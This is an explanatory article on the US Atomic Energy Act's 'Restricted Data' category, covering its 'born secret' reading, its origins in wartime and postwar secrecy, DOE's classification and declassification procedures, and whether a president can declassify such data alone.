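# Restricted Data under the US Atomic Energy Act, and whether its approach suits other dangerous technologies

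## What is Restricted Data?

Restricted Data is a category of nuclear information that United States law makes secret by definition. Congress created it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it, with slightly different wording, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which remains in force. The category covers three subjects: nuclear weapons, the production of the materials that can sustain a nuclear explosion, and the use of those materials to generate energy. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, ran the system at first. The Department of Energy (DOE) now holds most of the AEC's powers over classification, although the text of the Act still refers to "the Commission".

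Information is Restricted Data because of its subject, no matter who produced it, and it remains so until the government releases it. Most other American government secrets become secret only when an official decides they should be. On a common reading of the Atomic Energy Act, known as "born secret" or "born classified", even an idea that a private person works out alone is secret from the moment it exists. People who worry about dangerous knowledge in cryptography, biology and, more recently, artificial intelligence have asked whether the same approach would suit those fields.

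### The definition

Section 11(y) of the Act, codified at 42 U.S.C. § 2014(y), now defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" any of three things: the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons"; "the production of special nuclear material", meaning plutonium and enriched uranium; and "the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy". The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category under section 142 of the Act.

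To see how much this definition covers, suppose that three people separately calculate how the core of a certain bomb design would behave as it detonates, and all get the same answer. One is a physicist at a government weapons laboratory, another is an engineer at a federal contractor, and the third is a student at home with library books, a computer and no security clearance.

The Act defines "design" broadly enough to include calculations. The term covers drawings and specifications, but also the research and development data behind them, and "research and development" includes "theoretical analysis". Pure theory about a weapon therefore counts as much as a blueprint does. The Act also defines "atomic energy" as energy from fission or any other nuclear transformation, so hydrogen bombs are covered along with fission bombs. The main thing excluded from the definition of "atomic weapon" is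 the vehicle that carries it, such as a missile or an aircraft, as long as the two can be separated.

The part of the definition on special nuclear material concerns industry more than weapons design. "Producing" such material includes making it and separating it from other substances, so the definition covers enriching uranium, running reactors that breed plutonium, and chemically recovering plutonium from used fuel. The Act defines natural uranium and thorium separately as "source material", a term that does not appear in the definition of Restricted Data.

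The energy part of the definition is surprisingly broad, covering civilian power stations as fully as submarine reactors. Anyone can buy a textbook on power reactors because the government has released the information in it. DOE's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), now presumes that information on civilian power reactors is unclassified, except for enrichment technology. It presumes that information on the special features of military reactors, especially naval ones, is classified.

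The definition lacks several conditions that a reader might expect in a secrecy law. It applies regardless of who produced the data, who paid for the work, who owns the result or whether the author used secret sources. The physicist's, the engineer's and the student's calculations all concern the design of an atomic weapon, and the definition's wording does not distinguish between them.

### Secrecy as the starting point

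The phrase "all data" makes everything on the three subjects Restricted Data, and the exclusion removes only what the government has acted to remove. Under Section 142(a), as printed in the U.S. Code, the Commission determines from time to time which data could be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security", and then declassifies them. Data stay restricted until the Commission does this, even if officials have neglected to review them or don't know they exist.

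Harm is considered only when deciding whether to declassify information. The definition of Restricted Data sets no threshold of danger, so it covers trivial facts about a bomb as well as crucial ones. Under DOE's rule, an unauthorized disclosure does not by itself declassify information, though a sufficiently credible one leads a senior DOE official to consider declassifying it.

Restricted Data also includes work done abroad. Section 142(e) allows officials to remove information about other nations' atomic programs from the category. Arvin Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the American system, infers that such information must have been Restricted Data to begin with. The definition would also cover the same bomb calculation if a foreign laboratory had made it.

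### How other secrets come about

The ordinary system of secrecy protects what is called National Security Information. It rests on Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. The *Introduction* to the nuclear rule in the Code of Federal Regulations still named that as the governing order in August 2026.

Section 1.1 of the order allows information to be classified only if it meets four conditions. An official with classification authority must classify it. The government must own or control it, or it must have been produced by or for the government. It must fall under one of the subjects the order lists. And the official must determine that disclosing it could reasonably be expected to damage national security.

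If the Atomic Energy Act did not exist, an official could classify the physicist's calculation, because it belongs to the government, and the engineer's, because it was produced for the government. Neither would be secret until an official did so. The student's calculation fails the ownership condition, so no official could classify it under the order, however dangerous it was, unless the government first gained control of it. Executive-order classification therefore protects the government's own secrets and does not extend to private ideas, a limit the Atomic Energy Act does not have.

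The defaults are also opposite, so if no one acts, information stays open under the order but restricted under the Act. A guide to National Security Information states how long each item will stay classified, and a document can be declassified automatically on a set date. By contrast, documents that contain Restricted Data carry no such date, and DOE's rule excludes them from automatic declassification.

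### Category and level

Restricted Data is a category of classified information, though people often mistake it for a level of secrecy. The category shows which law makes the information secret, while the level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) shows how much damage disclosure would do. A classified page has both, so a Secret page may contain Restricted Data or only National Security Information.

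The Code of Federal Regulations sets the classification level of nuclear information by the harm its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Information is Top Secret if the expected harm is "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, and Secret if it is "serious damage". It is Confidential, the lowest level, if the harm is "undue risk to the common defense and security", the same phrase the Act uses in its test for release. An official must be able to identify or describe the harm at each level.

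The statutory definition of Restricted Data contains no classification levels, so a person must always decide the level, even when information falls into the category without anyone's decision. The Director of DOE's Office of Classification assigns a level when determining that new information is Restricted Data. Classification guides are official lists of topics that state whether, and at what level, each topic is classified. If the laboratory physicist's calculation is too new for any guide to cover, the laboratory must protect it as at least Secret Restricted Data while the Director decides.

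The name adds to the confusion because the Army's Manhattan District, which built the first atomic bombs, used "Restricted" during the Second World War as the lowest of four grades of secrecy. Quist records that the District's security manual of November 1945 applied that grade to "relatively unimportant" administrative and technical matters. Restricted Data is unrelated to that grade, and much of it is among the most closely held information in the country.

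### Related categories

*Formerly Restricted Data* is information that DOE and the Department of Defense have jointly removed from Restricted Data because it relates mainly to the military use of nuclear weapons, such as where they are deployed, and because they judge that the ordinary classification system can protect it adequately. Despite the name, it is still classified. The change lets military personnel see it with their military clearances instead of the special clearance that Restricted Data requires. The Act still forbids sharing it with another country except under a formal agreement. The bomb calculation would not qualify because it concerns how a weapon works, not how armed forces use one.

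*Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information* is information about other countries' nuclear programs that DOE and the Director of National Intelligence have jointly moved out of Restricted Data so that intelligence agencies can share it more easily. It also remains classified. The Federal Register's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the notice that accompanied DOE's current rule, explains that the category had no name or special marking until 2010. Before then, agencies handled these documents much like other National Security Information, and no marking showed that they were exempt from automatic declassification. The foreign laboratory's version of the calculation could fall into this category, but the rule excludes information about the British and Canadian programs.

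*Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* is a lesser category of sensitive government information, mostly about the design and security of nuclear defense facilities and materials. It is unclassified, but DOE may still withhold it from the public. Congress authorized the category in 1981, at DOE's request, in section 148 of the Act. A year earlier, Congress had created a similar category, Safeguards Information, for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants. Safeguards Information describes how licensees guard their plants and materials against theft and sabotage. The licensees usually own this information, so the Commission could not have used the executive order to protect it and had to ask Congress for a statute.

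### "Born secret" as a reading of the Act

The Act implies that Restricted Data is classified but does not say so outright, and it never uses the phrase "born secret". According to Quist, the Act defines Restricted Data, prescribes very strict controls on it, and provides for its declassification. Readers infer that the data is classified because only something classified can be declassified. The Act's statement of purpose, in the U.S. Code, supports this inference. It lists a program for spreading "unclassified" technical information alongside one for controlling and declassifying Restricted Data, as though the two kinds of information were opposites.

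A stronger argument comes from section 142, which is headed "Classification and declassification of Restricted Data". It lets officials declassify data, move them to another category and, since a 2013 amendment, move some of them back. But it gives officials no stated power to put new information into the category for the first time, so information must enter simply by fitting the definition. Quist concludes outright that information is Restricted Data from the moment it originates, and that the government can only remove it from the category. He calls this arrangement unique in American classification.

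The Act forbids the student to communicate her answer to anyone not authorized to receive it, though it does not forbid her to do the calculation. Quist adds that someone in her position, without a clearance, might not even be allowed to keep her own work.

DOE's rule only partly fits the "born secret" reading. Consistent with that reading, it applies to any person who generates potential Restricted Data, and it presumes that new information within the definition is classified until the Director of the Office of Classification has ruled on it. But the rule allows new information to be classified as Restricted Data only if its release is also reasonably likely to cause undue risk, a test that the statutory definition lacks. It also treats private work separately. DOE "may" classify information that someone produced without a government contract, but only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of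 Energy can do so, in writing, and neither can delegate the task.

The rule's wording supports two answers to whether the student's calculation is Restricted Data on the day she finishes it. If the born secret reading is right, it already is, and the Secretary's signature merely confirms this. If the section on private information means what its verb suggests, the calculation becomes Restricted Data only when the Secretary signs.

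Quist thinks the regulators were wrong to tell officials, in the first version of the rule in 1998, not to classify information if they had significant doubt about the need. He objects that the Act itself classifies the information and leaves officials no such choice. The current version of the rule keeps the instruction. Quist reconciles the rule with the statute by describing the practice as two decisions made together. Officials ask whether new information fits the definition of Restricted Data, and if it does, they ask whether they can declassify it at once.

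Quist has the stronger argument on the text alone, because a regulation cannot narrow a definition that Congress wrote. The rule is still good evidence of how DOE chooses to use its power, and it treats private work much more leniently than officials would if they applied the statute literally. The courts have not settled the matter. The government has sued an unwilling private party over Restricted Data only once. It sued *The Progressive* magazine in 1979 and then dropped the suit.

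The student's protection is also less secure than the definition that puts her at risk. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating*, a direct final rule, lists the nuclear classification rule among dozens of regulations that are to receive a conditional sunset date, when they will lapse unless the department extends them. If the classification rule lapsed, the Act's definition would still cover her calculation, but the Secretary or Deputy Secretary's signature would no longer be required.

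## Why did Congress make atomic knowledge secret by law?

American physicists began keeping atomic research secret before their government took any interest in secrecy. The military took over their arrangement during the war and made it far stricter. When Congress wrote a law in 1946, nearly everything about atomic energy was already secret, and lawmakers decided to keep it secret until officials chose to release it.

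### The physicists' own censorship

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split the nucleus of a uranium atom. If each split nucleus also released neutrons, those neutrons might split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently moved to New York, had worried about such a reaction since 1933. He feared that Germany would build a bomb, and he wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on fission.

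The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed what happened next from letters and interviews. Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and regarded publication as basic to scientific morality. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about fission without mentioning secrecy. No cable had come by March, when the French published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

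The Columbia physicists found the same thing that month, as German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi now agreed to a delay, because most of his colleagues wanted one. Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals, so that submission dates would show who made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would see the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

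Joliot refused. His team replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported neutrons from uranium. Szilard pointed out that the report concerned a different and harmless effect, but Joliot still published. According to Weart, the French doubted that everyone would honor an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for work on nuclear power, and they expected private copies to reach Germany anyway. Columbia then published too. A second French paper, in April, led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which began supporting uranium research.

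Szilard tried again in 1940, starting with his own paper on reactors, which he asked the *Physical Review* not to print. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, had meanwhile measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and their measurement showed that carbon, in the form of graphite, would work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested suppressing the result, but George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, asked him to keep it secret.

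German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and gave up on graphite. They turned to heavy water but could never get enough of it. Quist, in his chapter *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, writes that the shortage kept them from doing key experiments, and that their program might have gone quite differently had they seen the American figure. Weart thinks that publishing the figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. Both are guessing at how the Germans would have treated a foreign result that contradicted their own. American secrecy removed one obvious way for the Germans to discover their mistake, though it did not cause the mistake.

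Relying on each author to spot the danger was also a weakness, because an author could miss it. In late May 1940 Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that reactors could make a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. A few weeks later the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had carried out the first step of the process without noticing its connection with fission. Annoyed British scientists protested through their embassy.

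Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was by then setting up a more systematic review of fission papers. He chaired a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated the papers by mail, released the innocuous ones, and limited the sensitive ones to a small circle of researchers. Breit told authors that he expected to publish their work eventually with its original date, so they would not lose credit for a discovery by withholding it. Within a few weeks he had stopped the publication of all sensitive American work on fission, with no government participation.

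The discoverers of plutonium accepted similar terms. They submitted their findings to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to a review in Inference (2021) of Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data*, the main modern history of nuclear secrecy. But Quist reports that a Soviet expert noticed how few American articles on the atomic nucleus were appearing and concluded that the United States had classified the subject.

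### Secrecy in wartime

In June 1940 President Roosevelt approved the creation of the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), in which civilian scientists worked on weapons for the armed forces. Its chairman, Vannevar Bush, and his colleagues had to convince skeptical officers that academics could keep secrets. They required oaths and secrecy pledges, and they adopted compartmentalization, giving each person only the classified information his task required. Quist found that leading civilian scientists imposed this rule before the Army did, although the scientists who later complained about it usually blamed the Army.

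The Army took over the bomb project in 1942, and General Leslie Groves applied the rule throughout it. His staff divided up blueprints and spread orders for raw materials among many suppliers so that few outsiders could guess the purpose. Richard Hewlett, chief historian of the Department of Energy, wrote in a study appended to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) that barely twenty officials had formal access to information from every part of the project. Everything about the project, including its existence, was secret from the start, and Hewlett traces the idea of "born classified" information to this experience.

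Groves later defended compartmentalization by saying it kept scientists at work. He testified that if they could see the whole project, they would be "frittering from one thing to another". Szilard, who had done more than anyone to start the secrecy, came to think this form of it was a disaster. He told a Senate committee in December 1945 that compartmentalization had kept American scientists from realizing, in 1940, that they could separate enough of the right kind of uranium for a bomb. The Americans got that conclusion in 1941 from British scientists, who could talk to one another more freely. Szilard said that without the delay, the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. His estimate is speculative, and he was an open critic of Army control. But the NDRC's own secretary also thought the committee's parent agency had probably carried compartmentalization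 too far.

Outside the project, the government relied mostly on cooperation. From 1943, the Office of Censorship asked newspapers to avoid subjects such as "atom smashing", but could not force them to (Wellerstein, 2012, *A tale of openness and secrecy*). The Espionage Act of 1917 allowed prosecutors to charge a scientist or soldier who leaked a secret, but they had almost never used it against a newspaper that printed one. The Office of Censorship closed when the war ended, leaving no system to cover people who had never worked for the government.

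### From free exchange to control

After Hiroshima, many Manhattan Project scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept". They said Soviet physicists could discover the same facts about nature, and secrecy would slow them only slightly while damaging American research. President Truman disagreed, and in October 1945 he urged Congress to act quickly, arguing that the forces involved were "too dangerous to fit into any of our usual concepts".

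The War Department had already drafted a bill, known as May-Johnson after its sponsors. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, scientists passionately resisted the bill's provisions for military oversight of nuclear policy, which they saw as a threat to research. The bill stalled, and on 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced another.

McMahon's bill started from the principle that scientists should exchange information freely. Its section on information, titled "Dissemination of Information", divided atomic knowledge into two categories. Anyone could publish "basic scientific information", which included theory and the results that scientists could achieve. A new Atomic Energy Commission could restrict "related technical information", the processes and techniques for achieving those results, and violators would face penalties under the Espionage Act.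 The bill was permissive only about knowledge, and it gave the government a monopoly on fissionable material and the plants that used it.

The committee heard two serious objections. One witness, W. H. Davis, testified that basic science and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion", so nobody could reliably draw the line the bill depended on. Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, attacked the reliance on the Espionage Act. He said the act did not clearly prohibit even a former government employee from passing on military information unless prosecutors could show subversive intent, and did not cover militarily valuable information that private persons had developed themselves.

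In early 1946, while the committee was at work, Canadian authorities arrested 22 people in connection with passing American atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Hewlett gives the spy scare a limited part in the law. The senators already cared more about protecting "the secret" than the scientists did, and the arrests reinforced that inclination. Patterson's complaint and the difficulty of separating science from technique would have remained even without the spying.

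In April the committee rewrote the bill. It made every other goal subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security", and it renamed the information section "Control of Information". It dropped the distinction between science and technique and replaced the references to the Espionage Act with the bill's own penalties. It also created the category of Restricted Data, which made secrecy the default.

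According to Hewlett, the committee made secrecy the default because it already was. The Army had classified everything that the new category covered, and all of it stayed secret unless someone decided to release it. The committee included power stations because many witnesses had told the senators that peaceful and military uses could not be separated, since a country running reactors for electricity would also be making plutonium.

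The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* kept traces of the original bill. Its stated purposes include a program for the "control of scientific and technical information" that would also permit the information to be shared. Even this was too generous for conservatives in the House, who called the bill a plot to hand the bomb to the Soviet Union. Their attempt to return the whole project to military control for five years failed, but they did raise the maximum penalty for atomic espionage from twenty years in prison to death. A motion to send the bill back to committee failed by only nine votes. Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946.

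### The changes of 1954

The 1946 law soon hindered nuclear power because companies could not see the information they needed to design power stations. By 1953 American industry was pressing for access to reactor technology. President Eisenhower also wanted to share industrial uses of atomic energy with friendly countries, a policy he announced to the United Nations that December as Atoms for Peace. Congress replaced the law in August 1954, opening reactor work to private companies but changing the definition of Restricted Data only slightly.

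| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" | "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons" |
| Materials | "production of fissionable material" | "production of special nuclear material" |
| Energy | "use of fissionable material in the production of power" | "use of special nuclear material in the production of energy" |
| Test for release | publication "without adversely affecting the common defense and security" | publication "without undue risk to the common defense and security" |
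| Reasons for sharing information | "scientific progress" | "scientific and industrial progress and public understanding" |

The new term for materials allowed the Act to cover fuel for fusion reactors, which the government had begun to study. The change in the test for release mattered more. Read strictly, "adversely affecting" ruled out publication if it would do any harm, and almost any useful information about reactors might help another country develop a bomb. "Undue risk" let officials accept some danger in return for a benefit. Quist describes the change as a deliberate shift toward releasing more. Congress also required continuous review of Restricted Data.

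The physics that had justified such wide secrecy in 1946 had not changed, and lawmakers still understood that reactors brought a country closer to weapons. They now relied on safeguards against the diversion of material, and in Quist's view they implicitly accepted that some countries might use American reactors to make bombs anyway.

### Did Congress mean to cover private ideas?

Neither Act specifies whether "all data" in its definition includes the work of someone with no connection to the government, such as the student with her library books. James Newman and Byron Miller, who had both worked for McMahon's committee, had no doubt that it did. In a 1948 book, they wrote that whether data came from a government laboratory or a scientist's private research, "the interdict covers them in either case".

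Mary Cheh, a law professor whose 1980 article the House Committee on Government Operations reprinted with its report, found that theirs was the only direct evidence. Speakers in the 1946 debates never mentioned private work and consistently treated atomic secrets as government property. Much of the Act, such as the rules on who may be given "access" to Restricted Data, makes sense only on that assumption. She concluded that if Congress meant to control private ideas, it did so in a "highly ambiguous" way.

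Government lawyers also disagreed about whether Congress had meant the law to cover private work. In 1947 the Attorney General found "considerable indication" that it had, but suggested adding the words "whatever the source of origin" to remove doubt. Congress never added them. In 1965 Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, argued that Congress would have openly announced such a drastic step. The Commission's lawyer replied that Barrett was forgetting the mood of 1945 and 1946, when protecting the secret of the bomb came before everything else.

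Private research on the bomb was under way before Congress passed the Act. In the fall of 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, set out to deduce how it worked from published sources. Wellerstein writes that they prepared a book and held a press conference against censorship in the spring of 1946, around the time the committee was rewriting McMahon's bill. The director of Los Alamos advised the War Department not to comment on work from outside the project. Groves insisted on removing a section about bomb design, and the physicists gave in. Wellerstein calls the Act that followed "vague" on whether it covered people like them. The New York City Bar Association therefore cannot have been quite right when it suggested in 1967 that this question had not come up, on the grounds that private research of military importance began only after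 1954.

By 1954 at least one member of Congress, Representative Carl Durham, was worried that a physicist who had never seen a classified document might write a newspaper article that could be construed as classified. He raised the possibility with a witness. The joint committee handling the bill switched for a time from automatic secrecy to a system in which the Commission would have to actively decide to classify information. It switched back after an Assistant Attorney General, J. Lee Rankin, warned that prosecutors in espionage cases would then have to prove that each secret had been properly classified, and might have to reveal secret classification guides in court. Congress therefore kept automatic secrecy to make prosecution easier, without settling what it meant for private citizens.

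Hewlett does not claim that Congress settled the question in 1946 either. He finds the "seed" of the born-classified idea in the definition and credits the Commission with turning it into a working assumption. Cheh is right that Congress as a whole never debated control over private thought, but she gives too little weight to Patterson's testimony. He told the committee that existing law did not cover information developed by private persons, and the committee responded with a definition that had no exception for them. The drafters probably meant it to apply to everyone, though most of the members who voted for it may never have considered the point.

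## Who decides what is Restricted Data, and how is it released?

Congress defined Restricted Data, but Department of Energy officials decide nearly every case under that definition. Senator McMahon said that the agency in charge "can only reduce—it can not enlarge—the scope of the crime". Wellerstein explains in *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?* (2022) that a classification expert is therefore supposed only to recognize the Restricted Data in a document.

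Officials follow the Department of Energy's nuclear classification rule, Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which binds every federal agency that handles nuclear secrets. The department planned to put a five-year sunset date on this rule and on its rules for access permits and for safeguarding Restricted Data. It withdrew the plan on 9 July 2026 after critics objected, but an identical proposal was still pending that month, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

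Suppose a university physicist calculates how plutonium behaves at extremely high pressure and wants to publish the result. Her method might interest scientists who study planetary interiors, but the numbers it produces for plutonium might interest bomb designers.

### The officials and their guides

Two officials at DOE hold most of the power. The Director of the Office of Classification decides whether new information is Restricted Data and issues the classification guides. The Director of the Office of Environment, Health, Safety and Security decides what may be removed from the category and rules on final appeals. The Office of Classification is part of that larger office, so the official who rules on final appeals against its decisions also oversees it.

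Other agencies have narrower roles. DOE shares decisions about military information with the Department of Defense, and decisions about foreign information with the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission helps write guides for the programs it shares with DOE, and makes sure trained staff review sensitive documents from the facilities it licenses. None of these agencies can decide alone that new information is Restricted Data.

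| Decision | Who makes it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| New information is Restricted Data | Director, Office of Classification | It fits the definition, and its release would probably cause undue risk |
| Private information is Restricted Data | Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy | The rule gives no separate test |
| Declassification | Director, Environment, Health, Safety and Security; jointly with Defense if it mainly concerns military use | Publication would not cause undue risk |
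| Transfer to Formerly Restricted Data | DOE and Defense | It mainly concerns military use, and ordinary classification can protect it |
| Transfer of foreign nuclear information | DOE and the Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence work requires it, and ordinary classification can protect it |

Restricted Data Derivative Classifiers, who may work for the government or a contractor, make most everyday classification decisions. They compare a document with a classification guide, or with an older document whose paragraphs are marked, and mark the new one to match. Part 1045 limits them to subjects they know and requires them to retrain every two years. The new document's front page lists the classifier's name and the guide's title. Classifiers can raise a document's classification, but they need authority from DOE to declassify it.

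DOE limits even its unclassified guide entries to people who need them for their work, so the physicist can't check whether a guide already covers her result. A friend at a weapons laboratory can't tell her either, because people with access to Restricted Data may not confirm or expand on anything in the open literature that they suspect is secret.

### Judging a new result

Suppose first that the physicist works under a DOE contract. She takes her draft to a derivative classifier, who finds no guide that covers it. The classifier must consult the official who manages Restricted Data for the agency, and that official sends the draft to the Office of Classification. The Director has 30 days to say whether existing guidance covers the draft. If it doesn't, the Director must make a new decision and report it within 90 days of receiving the draft.

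Part 1045 first requires the Director to check that information is not being classified for a forbidden reason. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, spare anyone embarrassment, or restrain competition. They also may not use classification to withhold information that bears solely on the environment or on public or worker health and safety.

The Director next consults two lists of presumptions. One covers subjects that are generally Restricted Data, such as detailed weapon designs (even for retired weapons), the weaknesses of American weapons, and the critical steps in producing nuclear materials. The other covers subjects that are generally unclassified, such as basic science, magnetic confinement fusion, and the date, place and approximate yield of American nuclear tests. These presumptions are only starting points, and the Director can still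 decide against them when considering new information on a listed subject.

The physicist's result doesn't fit clearly on either list. Theoretical physics is presumed unclassified, and so are the properties of plutonium at standard temperature and pressure. But under the rule, material properties are presumed to be Restricted Data if they occur under the conditions of a nuclear explosion and are "principally useful only" for designing and analyzing weapons. Her best argument would be that planetary scientists need the same calculation, though an official might reply that they don't need the figures for plutonium.

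The Director then weighs seven considerations. One is whether the information is already so well known to knowledgeable people that classifying it would damage the system's credibility. Four concern harm: publication might help someone defeat American weapons, help another country make a bomb, help terrorists, or damage foreign relations. The other two favor release, because publication might benefit the public or make a government program cheaper or more acceptable. The rule does not rank these considerations, so two conscientious directors could reach different answers about the same paper. If there is significant doubt, however, the Director cannot classify the information.

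Rewriting the paper from published sources might not solve her problem. Several unclassified facts can become classified when someone combines them in a revealing way. A large collection of unclassified facts can also become classified if its selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value.

If the Director decides that the result is Restricted Data, the decision goes into a guide where appropriate. Derivative classifiers elsewhere can then apply it to similar work without asking again.

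### Private work and requests from the public

If the physicist had no government contract, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decides whether to classify her result. If either classifies it, DOE must publish a notice in the Federal Register. The notice need not describe the information, and it must protect both national security and the private party's interests. Part 1045 counts grantees as contractors but does not define "Government contract", so a federal grant might be enough to return her to the ordinary process. According to Secrecy News (2021), DOE last classified private information in 2001, and that information concerned SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium.

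The 30-day and 90-day deadlines are little help to her because they depend on an agency official forwarding the document, and a private university may have no such official. She can send the paper to the Office of Classification herself. The rule requires anyone who plans to publish potential Restricted Data to get it reviewed first, but it sets no time limit for that review. She can also write with a question about DOE's policies and procedures, and the Director should make every effort to answer within 60 days.

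A member of the public who thinks DOE should release something can submit a declassification proposal. The proposal must be in writing and describe the information, but it need not give a reason. The first version of the rule introduced these proposals in the 1990s, along with other measures that the Federal Register notice describes as increasing transparency and accountability. People who already have access to Restricted Data have the stronger right to make a formal challenge. Their agency must respond within 60 days, and they can appeal twice within DOE.

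Anyone can also request a particular document, either under the Freedom of Information Act or through mandatory declassification review. DOE reviewers go through it line by line and release what they can. They don't have to repeat a review done in the past two years. Mandatory declassification review also excludes technical designs and blueprints of nuclear weapons if they contain only Restricted Data. A requester who loses an appeal over ordinary secrets can turn to a panel drawn from several agencies, but that panel has no authority over Restricted Data, so DOE's decision is final within the executive branch.

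### Who may see it

If DOE classifies the physicist's paper, her students, colleagues and referees will need clearances to read it. DOE issues two kinds after a background investigation. An L clearance covers Confidential Restricted Data, and a Q clearance also covers Secret and Top Secret. A cleared person must also have a "need to know", meaning that their work requires the particular information, and must complete training on recognizing and handling Restricted Data.

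Companies that want to use Restricted Data in their own business can apply for an access permit. Under the current rules, set out in the eCFR's *Permits*, their employees still need security clearances. A basic permit covers Confidential data on several nuclear technologies, such as reactor fuel and the chemistry of plutonium separation, and DOE can add Secret data in specified fields. Permits normally last two years and cannot be transferred.

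In return, the company pays for its employees' clearances, and both company and employees waive damages if the government puts a secrecy order on a patent application that results from the access. Permits for isotope separation, the field that includes uranium enrichment, carry much heavier obligations. The company must report to DOE every quarter, let inspectors examine its experimental equipment, and license its inventions to the government at reasonable royalties. It must also keep secret the Restricted Data that its own employees develop, so it may need DOE's permission to share the results of research it paid for and owns.

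### The three exits

Section 142 of the Act, titled *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* in the U.S. Code, provides three ways to remove information from the category. Only declassification makes the information public. The official who decides whether to declassify it applies the same seven considerations that the Director of the Office of Classification applied when first judging it. The Act requires continuous review, which DOE carries out partly by checking its classification guides at least every five years.

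The physicist might propose declassification after other scientists publish similar figures. If DOE agreed, the information would become unclassified everywhere. An authorized person would still have to review each old document containing it before its release, because the document might contain other secrets.

If engineers instead used her figures to predict the yield of a deployed bomb, and military planners needed that prediction, DOE and the Department of Defense could move it to Formerly Restricted Data without moving the underlying calculation. The two departments must also agree before declassifying information of this kind. If they disagree about declassification, the president decides.

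Part 1045 ends the special status of foreign nuclear information once DOE declassifies the comparable American information. This rule would matter if an intelligence agency discovered that another country had made the same calculation.

### Returning data to the category

Until 2013 both transfers were permanent, because the Act gave nobody the power to put removed information back.

This became a problem because DOE had moved some weapon design information into Formerly Restricted Data to make it easier for the armed forces and intelligence agencies to use. In 2010 Andrew Weston-Dawkes of DOE's Office of Classification told an advisory board that the transferred material included "some of the most sensitive design information", on subjects such as arming weapons and controlling their use. In August 2011 Energy Secretary Steven Chu asked Congress for a change, arguing that this material needed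 the stronger protection given to Restricted Data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as "Restricted Data"* (2012) reported both and noted that DOE would not elaborate on Chu's statement.

Congress agreed in the annual defense act that became law in January 2013. The U.S. Code now lets DOE return information to the Restricted Data category if the needs that justified its transfer have ended or diminished, it would be better protected as Restricted Data, and the return serves national security. The Department of Defense must agree to the return of weapon information, and the Director of National Intelligence must agree to the return of information about foreign programs. DOE can return Formerly Restricted Data only if it relates to weapon design. Part 1045 omits this limit, but the limit still applies because a regulation cannot expand a power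 Congress granted.

The change made almost no immediate difference to the public, who could see neither kind of information. In *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info* (2012), the Federation of American Scientists hoped that the change would eventually help officials abolish Formerly Restricted Data. They could return the most sensitive information to Restricted Data, declassify the least sensitive, and move the rest into the ordinary classification system. Archivists would then have one fewer category to search for before releasing old records. DOE and the Department of Defense would both have to agree, and the category was still in the rule in 2026.

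The amendment did not create a way to restore declassified information to Restricted Data status. But the Director can still classify *new* information in a declassified field, unless it has already spread widely in the open literature. DOE might therefore release the physicist's first paper and classify a more precise follow-up.

### Can a president declassify Restricted Data alone?

In August 2022 the FBI searched Donald Trump's Florida home for government papers, some reportedly about nuclear weapons. His lawyers suggested that, as president, he had declassified whatever he took there.

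Wellerstein finds it plausible that a president can declassify ordinary secrets at will, because the authority to classify them comes from the president's own executive orders. In 1994 President Clinton declassified about 45 million pages in the National Archives with a single order. Wellerstein argues that Restricted Data is different because a statute governs its release. Under that statute, DOE starts the process and the president only settles disagreements between departments. The statute separately gives the president specific powers to share Restricted Data with allies. Wellerstein infers from these provisions that Congress did not mean to let presidents declassify Restricted Data at will.

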